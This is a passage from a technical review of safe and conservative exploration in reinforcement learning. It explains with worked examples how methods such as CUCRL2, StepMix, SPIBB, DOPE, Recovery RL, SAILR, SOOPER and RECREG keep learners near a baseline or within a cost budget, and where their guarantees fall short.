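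The bandit paper proposes two remedies. The learner can count the rewards it actually received from past exploration, minus an allowance for luck. It can also look for another promising action that passes the check before using the baseline. A third proposal relaxes the condition by checking it only at intervals. With a check every 30 episodes, the learner in the earlier example could get no reward in its first three episodes and make up for it with 27 baseline episodes.

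### Tasks that never end

A shop's stock doesn't reset after each episode, so a bad order this month affects next month. If the learner has let the shelves run empty, the baseline can't immediately earn its usual reward, so switching to it may not rebuild the budget at once. Garcelon and colleagues' second algorithm, CUCRL2, accounts for this by subtracting a further amount each time the policy changes.

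Its theorem, like Zhan and colleagues' bound, applies only where no damage is permanent, because it assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. The bound on how long the baseline is in control grows with the square root of the number of steps, rather than logarithmically.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a stock-control task with room for six items. The best policy earns an average of 0.603 per step, and the baseline earns 0.565. CUCRL2 never broke the condition at any loss limit they tried. The same learner without the condition often broke it in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, especially when the limit was tight. CUCRL2 took longer to learn, and it took longest under the tightest limits.

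In a maintenance task with 121 states, the learner decides when to replace worn parts. The baseline was a good rule that took a random action 30% of the time, and the allowed loss was only 0.1%. The unconstrained learner exceeded the allowed loss for 53% of the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 never exceeded it, but the paper doesn't report how many system failures it had. On the 12-square grid, where the allowed loss was 5%, the unconstrained version of CUCB-VI exceeded it for 83% of the first 300 episodes.

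In the stock-control test, the program re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data, which made the check less pessimistic. The regret proof doesn't cover this version.

The condition can also protect against a learner that never becomes good. In *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, Azize and Gaizi (2021) used the same stock-control task but restricted the learner to linear policies, which are poorly suited to the task. On its own, this learner did worse than the baseline throughout, but with a 10% loss limit, its regret stayed close to the baseline's.

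In *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), the learner shows two items at a time and observes which one is preferred. The table shows how limiting losses relative to the baseline affects regret in two experiments, with the unconstrained learner's regret set to 1.

| Experiment | Conservative learner | Baseline only |
|---|---|---|
| First algorithm (MaxInP) | 1.39 | About 4.9 |
| Second algorithm (BT-IGW) | 2.69 | About 6.6 |

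In the second experiment, the unconstrained learner started at 86% of the baseline's total and stayed below the limit for about 190 rounds. The conservative learner never fell below 101%. However, the condition counts only the better of the two items shown, so the other item can be poor. The comparison also leaves out the separate trial runs used to tune the conservative learners.

### A limit for every episode

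A learner can save its budget and use it all at once. After 900 baseline episodes, the learner in the example has saved 900 points, which easily covers a single disastrous episode and is enough for 100 episodes in a row that earn nothing.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, therefore require the policy used in each episode to have an expected reward above a fixed floor f:

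V(πₖ) ≥ f, for every episode k

Good episodes can no longer make up for a bad one, so the learner has to explore within an episode while keeping that episode's expected reward above the floor. StepMix, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, does this by letting the baseline act first and the new policy finish the episode, the same order as in JSRL. It calculates a pessimistic value for every possible handover point.

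Suppose an episode has three steps and the floor is 9:

| Steps under the baseline's control | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| First step | 7 |
| First two steps | 9.5 |
| All three steps | 10 |

The earliest handover that meets the floor is after step two, with 0.5 to spare. StepMix uses up this margin by mixing the two policies at step two. It gives the new policy a probability of

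(9.5 − 9) / (9.5 − 7) = 0.2

The baseline acts at the first step, the new policy acts at the second step 20% of the time, and the new policy always acts at the third. The pessimistic value of this mixture is 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 7 = 9. As the learner gathers data, the pessimistic values rise and the new policy takes over earlier. If even the baseline's pessimistic value is below the floor, the baseline acts at every step.

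A simpler version, EpsMix, draws one policy at random for the whole episode. If the baseline's pessimistic value is 10, the new policy's is 0 and the floor is 9, EpsMix uses the new policy in 10% of episodes. The floor holds only on average over the draw. One episode in ten could earn nothing, as often as under the cumulative condition, and the first episode could be one of them.

For StepMix, let m be the baseline's expected reward minus the floor. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most proportional to

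√(H³ · S · A · K) + H³ · S² · A + H³ · S · A · g · (1/m² + S/m)

The first term matches the best possible rate for learning without any condition. The last term is the extra loss from caution, and it doesn't grow with the number of episodes. DOPE and OptPess-LP, two earlier algorithms for limits on every episode, have bounds in which the main term is divided by m, so a tight limit slows them down throughout training.

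Li and colleagues describe the loss added by caution as near-optimal because it matches, up to a constant, a known lower bound for the cumulative condition. That lower bound contains 1/[m(m + g)], while their bound contains 1/m². Their term is larger by a factor of 1 + g/m, which is 5 if g is 2 and m is 0.5, and 21 if m falls to 0.1. The constant can therefore be large when the limit is tight, although their stricter condition may make some of the difference unavoidable.

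They tested StepMix and EpsMix on a random task with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Over ten trials, neither algorithm broke the condition and both found the best policy, EpsMix slightly sooner. An unconstrained learner also found it but broke the condition early on. A higher floor delayed learning, and a better baseline improved rewards throughout. In a second task with four states, DOPE left the baseline first but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, while OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

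These are tiny tasks with randomly drawn rewards, so they contain no special dangers. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) set similarly strict conditions for bandits by applying the limit to every round. Both assume that the learner knows the baseline's expected reward.

### Conservative exploration with neural networks

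The algorithms above count visits to each state, which is impossible when states are camera images or joint angles. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) returns to the cumulative condition and replaces the counts with estimates from stored episodes.

Daoudi and colleagues' first algorithm, COPTIMIST, reweights past episodes according to how likely the new policy would have been to produce them. It has a proven guarantee, but the margins of error used in the proof were too wide to be practical. In a version of Mountain Car where the baseline earned 17, the learner needed more than 5,000 episodes even after they capped the margin at 100. With the cap lowered to 20, the learner improved almost as fast as an unconstrained one without breaking the condition, but the proof does not cover margins capped by hand.

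For larger tasks, they trained several networks to predict the new policy's return, each on a different sample of the stored data. The pessimistic value is

average prediction − λ × standard deviation of the predictions

If five networks predict 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7. The pessimistic value is about 65 with λ = 5 and about 93 with λ = 1. Daoudi and colleagues used λ = 5 for a simulated running robot and the less cautious λ = 1 for a one-legged hopping robot, because the hopper needed more exploration to learn.

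The two robots stayed within the allowed 20% loss "most of the time". The networks still overrated new policies, so these had to be checked against a stricter limit to keep the robots within the actual one. A related method for balancing a pole stayed very close to the baseline at first and later reached the maximum reward, while the unconstrained learner fell far below the limit early in training.

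The results for these larger tasks come from only three runs per method. The baselines were also good policies, taken from halfway through successful training runs. Daoudi and colleagues note that the useful data these baselines collected helped the conservative learners learn faster.

### Improving on a baseline without exploring

Safe policy improvement avoids exploration by calculating a new policy only from a recording of the baseline at work. The goal is a new policy that, with high probability, achieves at least as much reward as the baseline, minus a small allowance.

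*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) describes safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). If the recorded data contain fewer than N examples of an action in a state, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline policy. It can redistribute the remaining probability only among actions with at least N examples in that state.

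Suppose that in some state the baseline takes three actions 60%, 38% and 2% of the time, the recording contains 600, 380 and 20 examples of them, and N is 50. The third action has fewer than N examples, so the new policy still takes it 2% of the time. The other 98% goes to whichever of the first two actions looks better. Twenty lucky results therefore can't make the new policy favour the third action. But the new policy would still take that action 2% of the time even if all 20 examples ended in a fall down the stairs.

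An action that the baseline never took has no examples and keeps a probability of zero, so the method can't discover it. A high N makes the new policy almost a copy of the baseline, and lowering N allows more improvement but also more risk.

The formal guarantee needs a huge amount of data. For 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and 95% confidence, Simão and colleagues' theorem requires about 33 million examples of an action in a state to reduce its main error term to a tenth of the maximum value. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls the data requirement substantial and presents SPIBB with a chosen threshold as the practical alternative. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) tries to reduce the requirement by using known structure in the environment.

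Another approach tests candidate policies after they are finished. *SNPL* (2025) calculates lower bounds for a set of policies and returns the baseline if none passes. This prevents a bad replacement, but the project may end without a new policy.

The two approaches can also be combined. When no baseline policy was available for StepMix, Li and colleagues learned one from recorded episodes. This worked in their experiments with 5,000 and 8,000 episodes, which is a lot for a task with five states and three steps.

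### Weak baselines and crashes within the limit

Requiring a learner to earn at least a fixed percentage of the baseline's reward makes sense only if zero reward is a meaningful reference point. If the baseline earns −10 per episode, the learner must earn at least −9 to meet a 90% requirement, and the baseline itself fails to do so. Garcelon and colleagues therefore assume that the baseline's reward is positive.

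Designers can meet this assumption by adding a constant to every reward, but that changes the limit. If they add 100 points to each episode in the first example, the baseline earns 110 and the condition requires 99. An episode that used to earn 0 now earns 100, so the learner can explore in every episode from the start. In their grid world, Garcelon and colleagues rescaled rewards between −20 and 10 to lie between 0 and 1, so the 5% limit there isn't 5% of the original reward. An absolute floor like Li and colleagues' avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose it.

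If the baseline is very weak, the limit allows almost any policy. For example, if the baseline earns 0.5 and the best policy earns 10, a 10% limit accepts any policy that earns at least 0.45. Li and colleagues point out that with a floor of zero their algorithm explores freely. Under the cumulative condition, a weak baseline can also increase the reward lost to caution, because each fallback episode earns so little. Garcelon and colleagues' bound on the extra regret is about 34 times as high for this baseline as for one that earns 9.

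Even with a strong baseline, the guarantee covers reward but not failures. Rules that withdraw a teacher by comparing returns have the same weakness. Suppose the baseline earns 10 per episode and never crashes, while a new policy earns 12 in most episodes but crashes in one out of 20, earning nothing. The new policy averages 11.4, so once the learner has enough data, it passes both the cumulative condition and the condition for every episode. The robot would crash about 50 times in 1,000 episodes. A penalty of 100 per crash would block this policy, but a penalty of 20 would not. A separate cost budget can limit crashes directly.

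## Handing control back when predicted harm exceeds a limit

A high average reward let the policy that crashed once in 20 episodes pass both of the reward-based conditions. A separate budget for harm would stop it. In a constrained decision problem, the learner receives a cost c as well as a reward r at every step, and it has to

maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

while keeping E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

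The number d is the cost budget. The designer decides what has a cost, such as a collision, a fall or time spent in a forbidden zone. If a crash costs 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else has a cost, the expected total cost without discounting equals the probability of a crash. The policy in the example has an expected cost of 0.05, so a budget of 0.01 excludes it however much reward it earns.

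The budget limits only the average cost per episode, though. With d = 0.01, the robot may still crash about ten times in 1,000 episodes. If costs vary in size, a budget of 10 allows one episode in 100 to have a cost of 1,000, as long as the others have none. Discounting loosens the limit further, because with γ = 0.99 a crash at step 100 counts as only 0.37 of a crash. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) consider such budgets often inappropriate when safety is critical, partly because they hold only on average.

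Many algorithms for constrained problems adjust a penalty on the cost until the policy meets the budget. These algorithms eventually produce a safe policy but offer no guarantee of safety during training, as Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*.

### Why safety from the first episode needs prior knowledge

Suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors. One leads to a shaft, and the robot can't tell which. If it picks the left door with probability p, it falls with probability p if the shaft is on the left and 1 − p if the shaft is on the right. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a risk below 50% in the first episode. The designer has to supply some knowledge, for example that a third route is safe.

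*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes that the learner starts with a baseline policy that meets the budget. The learner must also know the baseline's expected cost, d_b, which has to be strictly below d. The difference between the two is the room the learner has for exploration.

Their algorithm, DOPE, begins by running only the baseline, for a number of episodes proportional to

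S² · A · H⁴ / (d − d_b)²

for S states, A actions and H steps per episode, ignoring logarithms. These episodes show accurately what the baseline's own actions do. After that, the learner chooses a policy of its own for each episode. It adds a penalty to the estimated cost of every action, which is larger for actions it has seldom tried, and accepts only policies whose penalised cost stays within the budget. The baseline's familiar actions now carry small penalties, which leaves room to mix in a few unfamiliar ones.

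Such penalties can discourage exploration so much that the learner hardly ever leaves the baseline. DOPE counteracts this by giving rarely tried actions a bonus and planning with the most favourable dynamics that fit the data. The penalties are large enough to cover the error this assumption introduces into the predicted harm. With high probability, every policy DOPE uses stays within the budget, and regret over K episodes grows roughly with √K.

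Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a simulated media stream. At each of the ten steps in an episode, the learner chooses between a fast service, which delivers a packet 90% of the time, and a slow one, which does so 10% of the time. It tries to keep the device's buffer from running empty, but may use the fast service only five times per episode on average. The baseline used it once. Averaged over 20 runs, DOPE never exceeded the budget, while OptCMDP, an optimistic learner without the penalties, far exceeded it. OptPess-LP, which has the penalties but only one of DOPE's two forms of optimism, also stayed within the budget but took much longer to start improving. Less cautious baselines reduced DOPE's regret somewhat.

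The first phase can be very long. This task has 21 states, two actions and ten steps, so the formula gives about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the baseline used the fast service four times instead of once, the room for exploration would shrink from 4 to 1 and the formula would give 16 times as many episodes.

DOPE also fixes its policy before each episode, so it cannot intervene if the learner gets into trouble partway through.

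### Recovery RL and SAILR

PI-SRL can switch to the baseline policy during an episode, but it does so in unfamiliar states, whether or not they are dangerous. Two later methods predict danger directly.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use one policy to pursue reward and another, the recovery policy, to bring the robot back to safety. A neural network estimates the risk of each action:

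risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[ risk(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if state s is already a failure and 0 otherwise. With γ_risk = 1, this is the probability of a future failure. With a lower value, distant failures count for less, so the recovery policy may take over later. If γ_risk is 0.9, a crash certain to happen in 10 steps has a risk of 0.35, and one certain to happen in 20 steps has a risk of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.2, the recovery policy would take over only in the first case.

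At each step, the learner proposes an action. If the estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Both the risk estimate and the recovery policy are first trained on recorded data that include failures, some of which people may have staged under supervision, so the robot doesn't have to cause all of these failures itself while it learns. Both are then updated using the robot's own experience.

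Thananjeyan and colleagues also change the learner's data, recording the action it proposed with the result of the recovery policy's action. Suppose the learner proposes driving into a wall, and the recovery policy reverses instead. The data then record that driving at the wall moves the learner backwards and earns no reward. If the data recorded reversing as the action, the learner would find out what reversing does but would have no reason to stop proposing to drive into the wall.

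Experiments compared Recovery RL with five other methods on six simulated tasks, and on a surgical research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Its trade-off between successes and failures was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation, and three times better on the robot. These ratios measure efficiency and don't guarantee safety, because a method can have a good ratio and still cause failures.

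SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, compares the proposed action with what a backup policy would do:

added risk = risk(s, proposed action) − risk(s, backup's action)

Both terms estimate the probability of failure if the backup takes over after that action. The backup intervenes when the added risk exceeds a threshold. The table compares this with a fixed limit on total risk, as in Recovery RL, assuming for simplicity that both methods use the same estimates.

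| Risk of proposed action | Risk of backup's action | Fixed limit of 10% | Limit of 5 points on added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | Learner acts | Learner acts |
| 8% | 1% | Learner acts | Backup acts |
| 12% | 11% | Recovery policy acts | Learner acts |

In the last row, a takeover would hardly help, so SAILR leaves the learner in control. But small increases in risk can add up, because each accepted step may leave the robot in a state where the backup itself is less safe. With a threshold of 1 percentage point, the risk could rise by up to 50 points over 50 steps.

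When SAILR's backup takes over, it guides the real robot to safety, but the learner's record of the episode ends there with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the learner tries to avoid interventions. Any standard algorithm can then train the learner without having to handle a budget. The aim is a final policy that is safe without the backup.

If that algorithm comes within ε of the best policy for the altered task, the final policy's failure cost is at most ε above the backup's. Its reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most

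2P / (1 − γ) + ε

where P is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger an intervention. With γ = 0.99 and P = 5%, the first term is 10, in a task where no policy can earn more than 100. With P = 50%, it is 100 and the bound gives no information. A backup that intervenes too readily can therefore prevent the learner from ever finding the best route.

In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had a small fraction of the unsafe episodes that standard methods had during training. Its reward guarantee covers only the final policy, so reward during training could be very poor.

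### SOOPER: the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast

SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) keeps a running account of the cost within each episode. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), who introduced it in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious baseline policy, trained in a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action a at step t, the program calculates

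Φ = cost so far + γᵗ · Q_c(s, a)

Q_c is a pessimistic forecast of the cost if the learner takes the action and the baseline acts from then on. The learner acts if Φ is below the budget d; otherwise, the baseline takes over.

With a budget of 10, the rule works like this (the forecasts already include the discount):

| Cost so far | Forecast | Sum | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 9 | Learner |
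| 6 | 5 | 11 | Baseline |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | Learner |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 | Baseline |

The second and third rows have the same forecast, but in the third the learner has used less of its budget, so it can take the risk and enter states that the baseline would avoid.

Under this rule, if a proposed action fails the check, the baseline can always take over from the current state with the expected total harm still within the limit. This is because the check on the previous action already included the harm expected from letting the baseline finish the episode. The first step is also covered, because the baseline meets the limit from the start. Hans and colleagues' safety function for the gas turbine tested untried actions in a similar way, but it used the worst single reward instead of total harm.

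In the safety proof, once the baseline takes over, it keeps control until the episode ends. This matches the forecast, which assumes that the learner won't act again. PI-SRL instead returns control as soon as the state looks familiar.

The forecast comes from a learned model of the environment. In practice, this is a group of neural networks that predict the next state, and their disagreement measures uncertainty, as in Daoudi and colleagues' method:

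forecast = predicted cost + λ × uncertainty, summed over the remaining steps

Suppose the networks predict a further cost of 2, the uncertainties along the way add up to 1.5, and λ is 2. The forecast is 5, which exceeds the budget when added to the 6 already incurred, so the baseline takes over. After more episodes, the networks' predictions agree more closely and the uncertainties add up to only 0.5. The forecast for the same action is then 3, and the learner may try it. As the model improves, the learner may try more actions under the same budget.

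The choice of λ matters a great deal. The safety proof requires

λ = C · [ γ / (1 − γ) ] · (1 + √n) · β / σ

where n is the number of values that describe the state, β sets the width of the model's margin of error, σ is the size of the random disturbances, and C is at least the highest cost of a single step. With γ = 0.99, n = 4, C = β = 1 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 3,000. For any action to pass with a budget of 10, the average uncertainty per step would have to be below about 0.00003, so the baseline would do almost all the work. In a cart-and-pole task, Wendl and colleagues compared several values of λ. Higher values kept the cost within the budget more reliably, and lower ones earned more reward.

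### Simulated episodes that end at the fallback

The check keeps the real system safe, but it doesn't teach the learner to do without the baseline. SOOPER trains the learner inside its model, where a crash damages nothing. A simulated episode ends when the learner proposes an action that would hand control to the baseline on the real system. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the baseline would earn from that state.

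For example, suppose the baseline would earn at least 4 from the robot's current surroundings. A risky shortcut would earn 10 in total, but it earns 1 on the first step and then fails the check. The simulation stops there, and the shortcut scores 1 + 4 = 5, ignoring discounting. A longer route that passes every check earns 7, so the learner prefers it.

The learner can therefore beat the baseline's score only with a route that stays within the harm budget. At first, few routes pass this check, so handing control to the baseline is often the best choice. As the forecasts of harm become less pessimistic, more routes can run to the end in simulation, and the learner adopts any that beat the baseline.

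SAILR's fixed penalty can lead to a worse choice. If the best route that passed every check earned 3, SOOPER's learner would take the first step of the shortcut and let the baseline finish, for a total of 5. A learner with a penalty of −1 would score that choice as 1 − 1 = 0 and take the route worth 3.

Wendl and colleagues tested a version of SOOPER whose simulated episodes did not end when the baseline would have taken over. On the cart-and-pole task and a simulated race car, its learner kept proposing harmful behaviour and failed to find the best safe policy, probably because in simulation it collected rewards from actions that the check would have blocked in reality. When simulated episodes did end at the takeover, the learner used the baseline less and less.

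The learner also needs an incentive to gather data that would make the forecasts less pessimistic. SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the simulated rewards, so uncertainty raises an action's simulated reward but also makes the action more likely to fail the check. Some earlier methods, such as ActSafe (2025), explored first, ignoring reward, and only then looked for a good policy. Wendl and colleagues say ActSafe might therefore perform poorly during exploration. SOOPER's single objective avoids the separate phase, but the bonus still has to be the right size. In the cart-and-pole task, too small a bonus left the learner stuck with its early options, and too large a bonus reduced its reward.

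### What SOOPER's theorems assume

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. The regret theorem adds that the total reward lost over N episodes, compared with the best policy that meets the budget, grows at most in proportion to

Γ^(7/2) · √N

Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment from that many episodes. Both theorems rest on these assumptions:

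- Random disturbances are independent from one step to the next and follow a bell-shaped distribution.
- Small changes in the state or action cause only small changes in the next state, reward and cost, with known limits.
- The dynamics are smooth enough for the learner to generalise from limited data, and the designer knows a bound on their complexity.
- The true dynamics always lie within the model's margin of error.
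- The baseline meets the budget under every model that is plausible before training, and from every state it costs no more than the best safe policy would.

The second half of the last assumption is hard to satisfy, but violating it can only reduce reward, not safety. Suppose the budget is 10 and the best policy drives through a narrow gate at an additional cost of 2, while the baseline would add 8 from inside the gate. A learner that has already accumulated a cost of 3 must hand control to the baseline because 3 + 8 exceeds 10, even though it could have driven through by itself for a total of 5. Wendl and colleagues note that when this part of the assumption fails, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those from which the baseline can still take over within the budget.

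The regret theorem is unusual because it covers reward during training, whereas the guarantees for SAILR and ActSafe cover only the final policy. However, the average loss per episode is guaranteed to shrink towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N, as it does for very smooth dynamics.

The constants can also be enormous. The proof requires a baseline that acts somewhat randomly, and one constant contains the factor

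exp( D² / 2σ_a² )

where D is the largest possible distance between two actions and σ_a is the spread of the baseline's choices. For a car with steering and throttle, each between −1 and 1, D² is 8. With a spread of 1, the factor is about 55. With a spread of 0.2, it is about 10⁴³. The theorem therefore shows that learning succeeds eventually, but for a fairly consistent baseline it does not show that this happens within any realistic training time.

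### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged figure and a humanoid walk, steering a point robot past hazards, and driving a race car. They trained each baseline policy with slightly wrong physics, such as a different pole length, and then continued training with the correct physics. On each task, every method started from the same baseline policy and ran five times.

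The researchers recorded the highest cost during training, which is a better test of safe exploration than the cost of the final policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks. On each task, it performed at least as well as every other method that stayed within the budget. The other methods included SAILR and two standard algorithms for constrained problems. However, each recorded cost was an average over 128 episodes, so single episodes could have gone far over the budget.

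Further experiments changed the conditions:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Baseline learned from 2 million recorded steps | Within budget, with more reward than the other methods |
| Pole and cart seen only through small greyscale images | Within budget and close to the best possible reward |
| Random disturbance of up to 0.25 added to actions between −1 and 1 | Within budget on all five tasks, with no drop in performance |
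| Three baselines with different levels of caution | Within budget, and the same near-best result from each |

The disturbance test violates the theorem's assumption about noise, and the baselines had trained without such disturbances. Wendl and colleagues attribute the result to baselines that were conservative enough to withstand the disturbances.

In another test, the point robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its baseline had trained on, 0.15 instead of 0.3. SOOPER learned this within 200 episodes when its learner started as a copy of the baseline, but not when the learner started from scratch and the baseline was only a fallback. A version of SAILR that started from the same policy, with a simple braking rule as its backup, stayed within the budget but learned more slowly. Much of SOOPER's speed therefore came from copying the baseline at the start, and some from having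 a fallback that continued the task instead of stopping.

The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its baseline policy was trained in a simulator. Over five runs, the average harm stayed within the allowed limit throughout training, and the car ended with roughly twice the baseline's reward. A second experiment used a baseline learned from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving. The car again improved to near the best possible reward and stayed within the limit.

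These results are strong for a physical system, but the car may still have touched the tyres. The penalty for a collision rises with the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump counts little toward the limit. That is reasonable for a toy car and tyres, but with people in the way, the designer would need a much higher penalty for any contact.

### RECREG: learning the backup during training

SOOPER needs someone to provide a safe baseline, but RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, can train its backup policy alongside the learner. RECREG can also handle more complicated safety rules. For example, one rule in the game Seaquest requires a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The submarine's current position alone doesn't show whether it is breaking this rule, so the program has to track earlier events. In small tasks it adds a record of these events to the state,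 and in Seaquest it uses a neural network that summarises past observations.

The designer sets a limit ε on the probability of ever breaking the rule. RECREG divides it into a limit for each step, ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, which may add up to at most ε. The learner may take an action at step t only if

probability of breaking the rule, if the backup acts afterwards < εₜ

The backup policy acts when the predicted risk exceeds the limit. Dividing a 5% limit equally over 100 steps allows a risk of only 0.05% per step, which Goodall and Belardinelli describe as typically too conservative. They prefer to keep a running balance of the remaining risk and subtract only the risk of an immediate violation at each step. Subtracting the whole future risk every time would count the same danger repeatedly.

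Recovery RL estimates the risk of the learner and recovery policy acting together, so a learner that takes dangerous actions can make a recoverable state look unrecoverable. Suppose a robot on a ledge has a 30% chance of falling if the learner and backup keep sharing control, but only a 1% chance if the backup takes over at once. With a 5% limit, Recovery RL would intervene, but RECREG, which uses the 1% estimate, would let the learner continue. RECREG lets the learner act more freely as the backup improves.

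The overall guarantee holds only if the backup is safe enough from every starting state and the program can calculate the risk correctly. Neither condition holds at the start if nobody has supplied a backup or a model. RECREG therefore has three modes with different guarantees. In the first, the program has an exact model of how actions change the state, so it computes the safest backup in advance and meets the limit from the first episode. The second mode estimates this model by counting what happened after each action. The third learns the risk directly by trial and error, and its guarantee applies only once learning has converged.

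For the counting mode, the proof requires a number of visits to every pair of state and action proportional to

(H / ε′)² · S

ignoring logarithms, where H is how far ahead the program has to look to detect danger and ε′ is below the limit for a step. With 100 states, H = 10 and ε′ = 1%, that is about 100 million visits to each pair. The pairs include the dangerous ones, such as stepping off the ledge. The learner would have to do what the guarantee is meant to prevent, many times over, before the guarantee applied. RECREG doesn't escape the problem of the two doors.

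Early mistakes can also have a lasting effect on the learner. While the risk estimates are poor, the program may permit a dangerous shortcut, and the learner discovers that it earns a high reward. The learner may then keep proposing the shortcut even after the program starts blocking it. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that Recovery RL's way of recording proposed actions doesn't solve this. RECREG instead moves the value of any blocked action towards zero. If the shortcut has a value of 10 and the step size is 0.5, one rejection lowers it to 5, and the learner switches to a safe route with a value of 6.

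Zero works as a penalty only if rewards are never negative. If the learner lost 1 point at every step, a blocked action valued at zero would look better than any allowed one. The convergence proof assumes non-negative rewards, though one of the test tasks had negative returns.

That task appears in a comparison with ProbShield, which also requires known dynamics. RECREG was given the dynamics too, so the figures don't show how well a backup learned by trial and error would perform.

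| Task | Required safety | RECREG: safety and return | ProbShield: safety and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1%, −21.4 | 99.0%, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100%, 1.00 | 97.8%, 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7%, 26.3 | 98.5%, 19.0 |
| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7%, 0.995 | 99.3%, 0.966 |

RECREG earned more reward on every task. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety once, by no more than the stated margin of error.

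In a wider set of small tasks, RECREG nearly always reached the required safety level, while competing methods, including Recovery RL, were less consistent. It fell short mostly in tasks with many states, where the estimates were harder to learn. In Seaquest, a neural-network version scored higher than the competing methods and seldom broke the two rules. However, following one of those rules was largely a matter of playing well, and even a learner without any safety mechanism seldom broke it.

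The main comparison on the small tasks averages only the last 100 episodes of training. By then the backup has had time to learn, so the averages leave out failures that occur while it is still poor. SOOPER's tests recorded the highest level of harm reached at any point in training, but they always began with a safe baseline.

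## When the fallback policy is itself weak

The guarantees of SOOPER and RECREG depend on a safe fallback, but many projects have only a rough controller. Such a controller may still be good enough if its only weakness is earning little reward. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a method whose fallback must reach the goal reliably but can collect little reward on the way. A fallback that can't be relied on to rescue the system is a bigger problem.

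A weak fallback may fail to prevent a crash, as PI-SRL's very poor baseline did. The fallback's interventions can also distort what the learner learns, even if every rescue succeeds.

### Learning from actions the learner did not choose

Suppose two policies control a walking robot during a three-step episode:

| Step | Robot's state | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright | Learner | Long stride |
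| 2 | Tipping over | Fallback | Brace |
| 3 | Upright | Learner | Short stride |

Policy gradient methods such as PPO reinforce actions that led to high returns, but they assume that the learner's own policy chose those actions, an assumption that step 2 breaks.

Suppose a learner that is tipping over would brace 10% of the time and keep walking 90% of the time, and both actions lead to a return of 5. In a simple two-action policy, bracing changes the learner's preference for bracing by 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, and continuing to walk changes it by 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5. If the learner acts alone, the average change is 0.1 × 4.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0, which is right for two equally good actions. If the fallback always braces, the change is +4.5 every time, and the learner comes to prefer bracing even though it is no better than walking.

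The update can even have the wrong sign. If bracing leads to a return of only 2, a learner acting alone would change its preference for bracing by 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.27 on average and brace less often. With the fallback in control, the change is +1.8 every time.

PPO subtracts a predicted return from the actual return before each update. A perfect prediction would remove the error in this example, because the fallback's action would always earn the predicted return. But the predictions are poor early in training, when a fallback usually acts most. Q-learning avoids the problem because it is off-policy.

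### Masking the fallback's actions

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) presents a modified PPO of the same name, with a recovery policy that takes over whenever the robot leaves a designated safe region. The method corrects the update by leaving out the steps at which the recovery policy acted.

The correction follows from the probability of the whole episode, which in the example is

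π(a₁ | s₁) · μ(a₂ | s₂) · π(a₃ | s₃) × the probabilities of the environment's responses

Here π is the learner's policy and μ is the fallback's. Training changes only π, so step 2 contributes nothing to the gradient:

gradient = E[ G · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ], summed over the steps at which the learner acted

G is the return of the whole episode, including the steps the fallback controlled. If the rescue wastes time or fails, the lower return is still attributed to the learner's long stride at step 1.

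Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this is the exact gradient of the return that the learner and the fallback obtain together. PPO's usual approximations make the practical update inexact. The proof assumes that the fallback stays the same during training and that which policy acts depends only on the state. It therefore covers a fixed handover step, as in Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, but not rules that depend on the proposed action, as in Recovery RL and SAILR.

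The usual way to correct for another policy's data is importance weighting, which multiplies each update by

probability that the learner would choose the action / probability that the fallback would choose it

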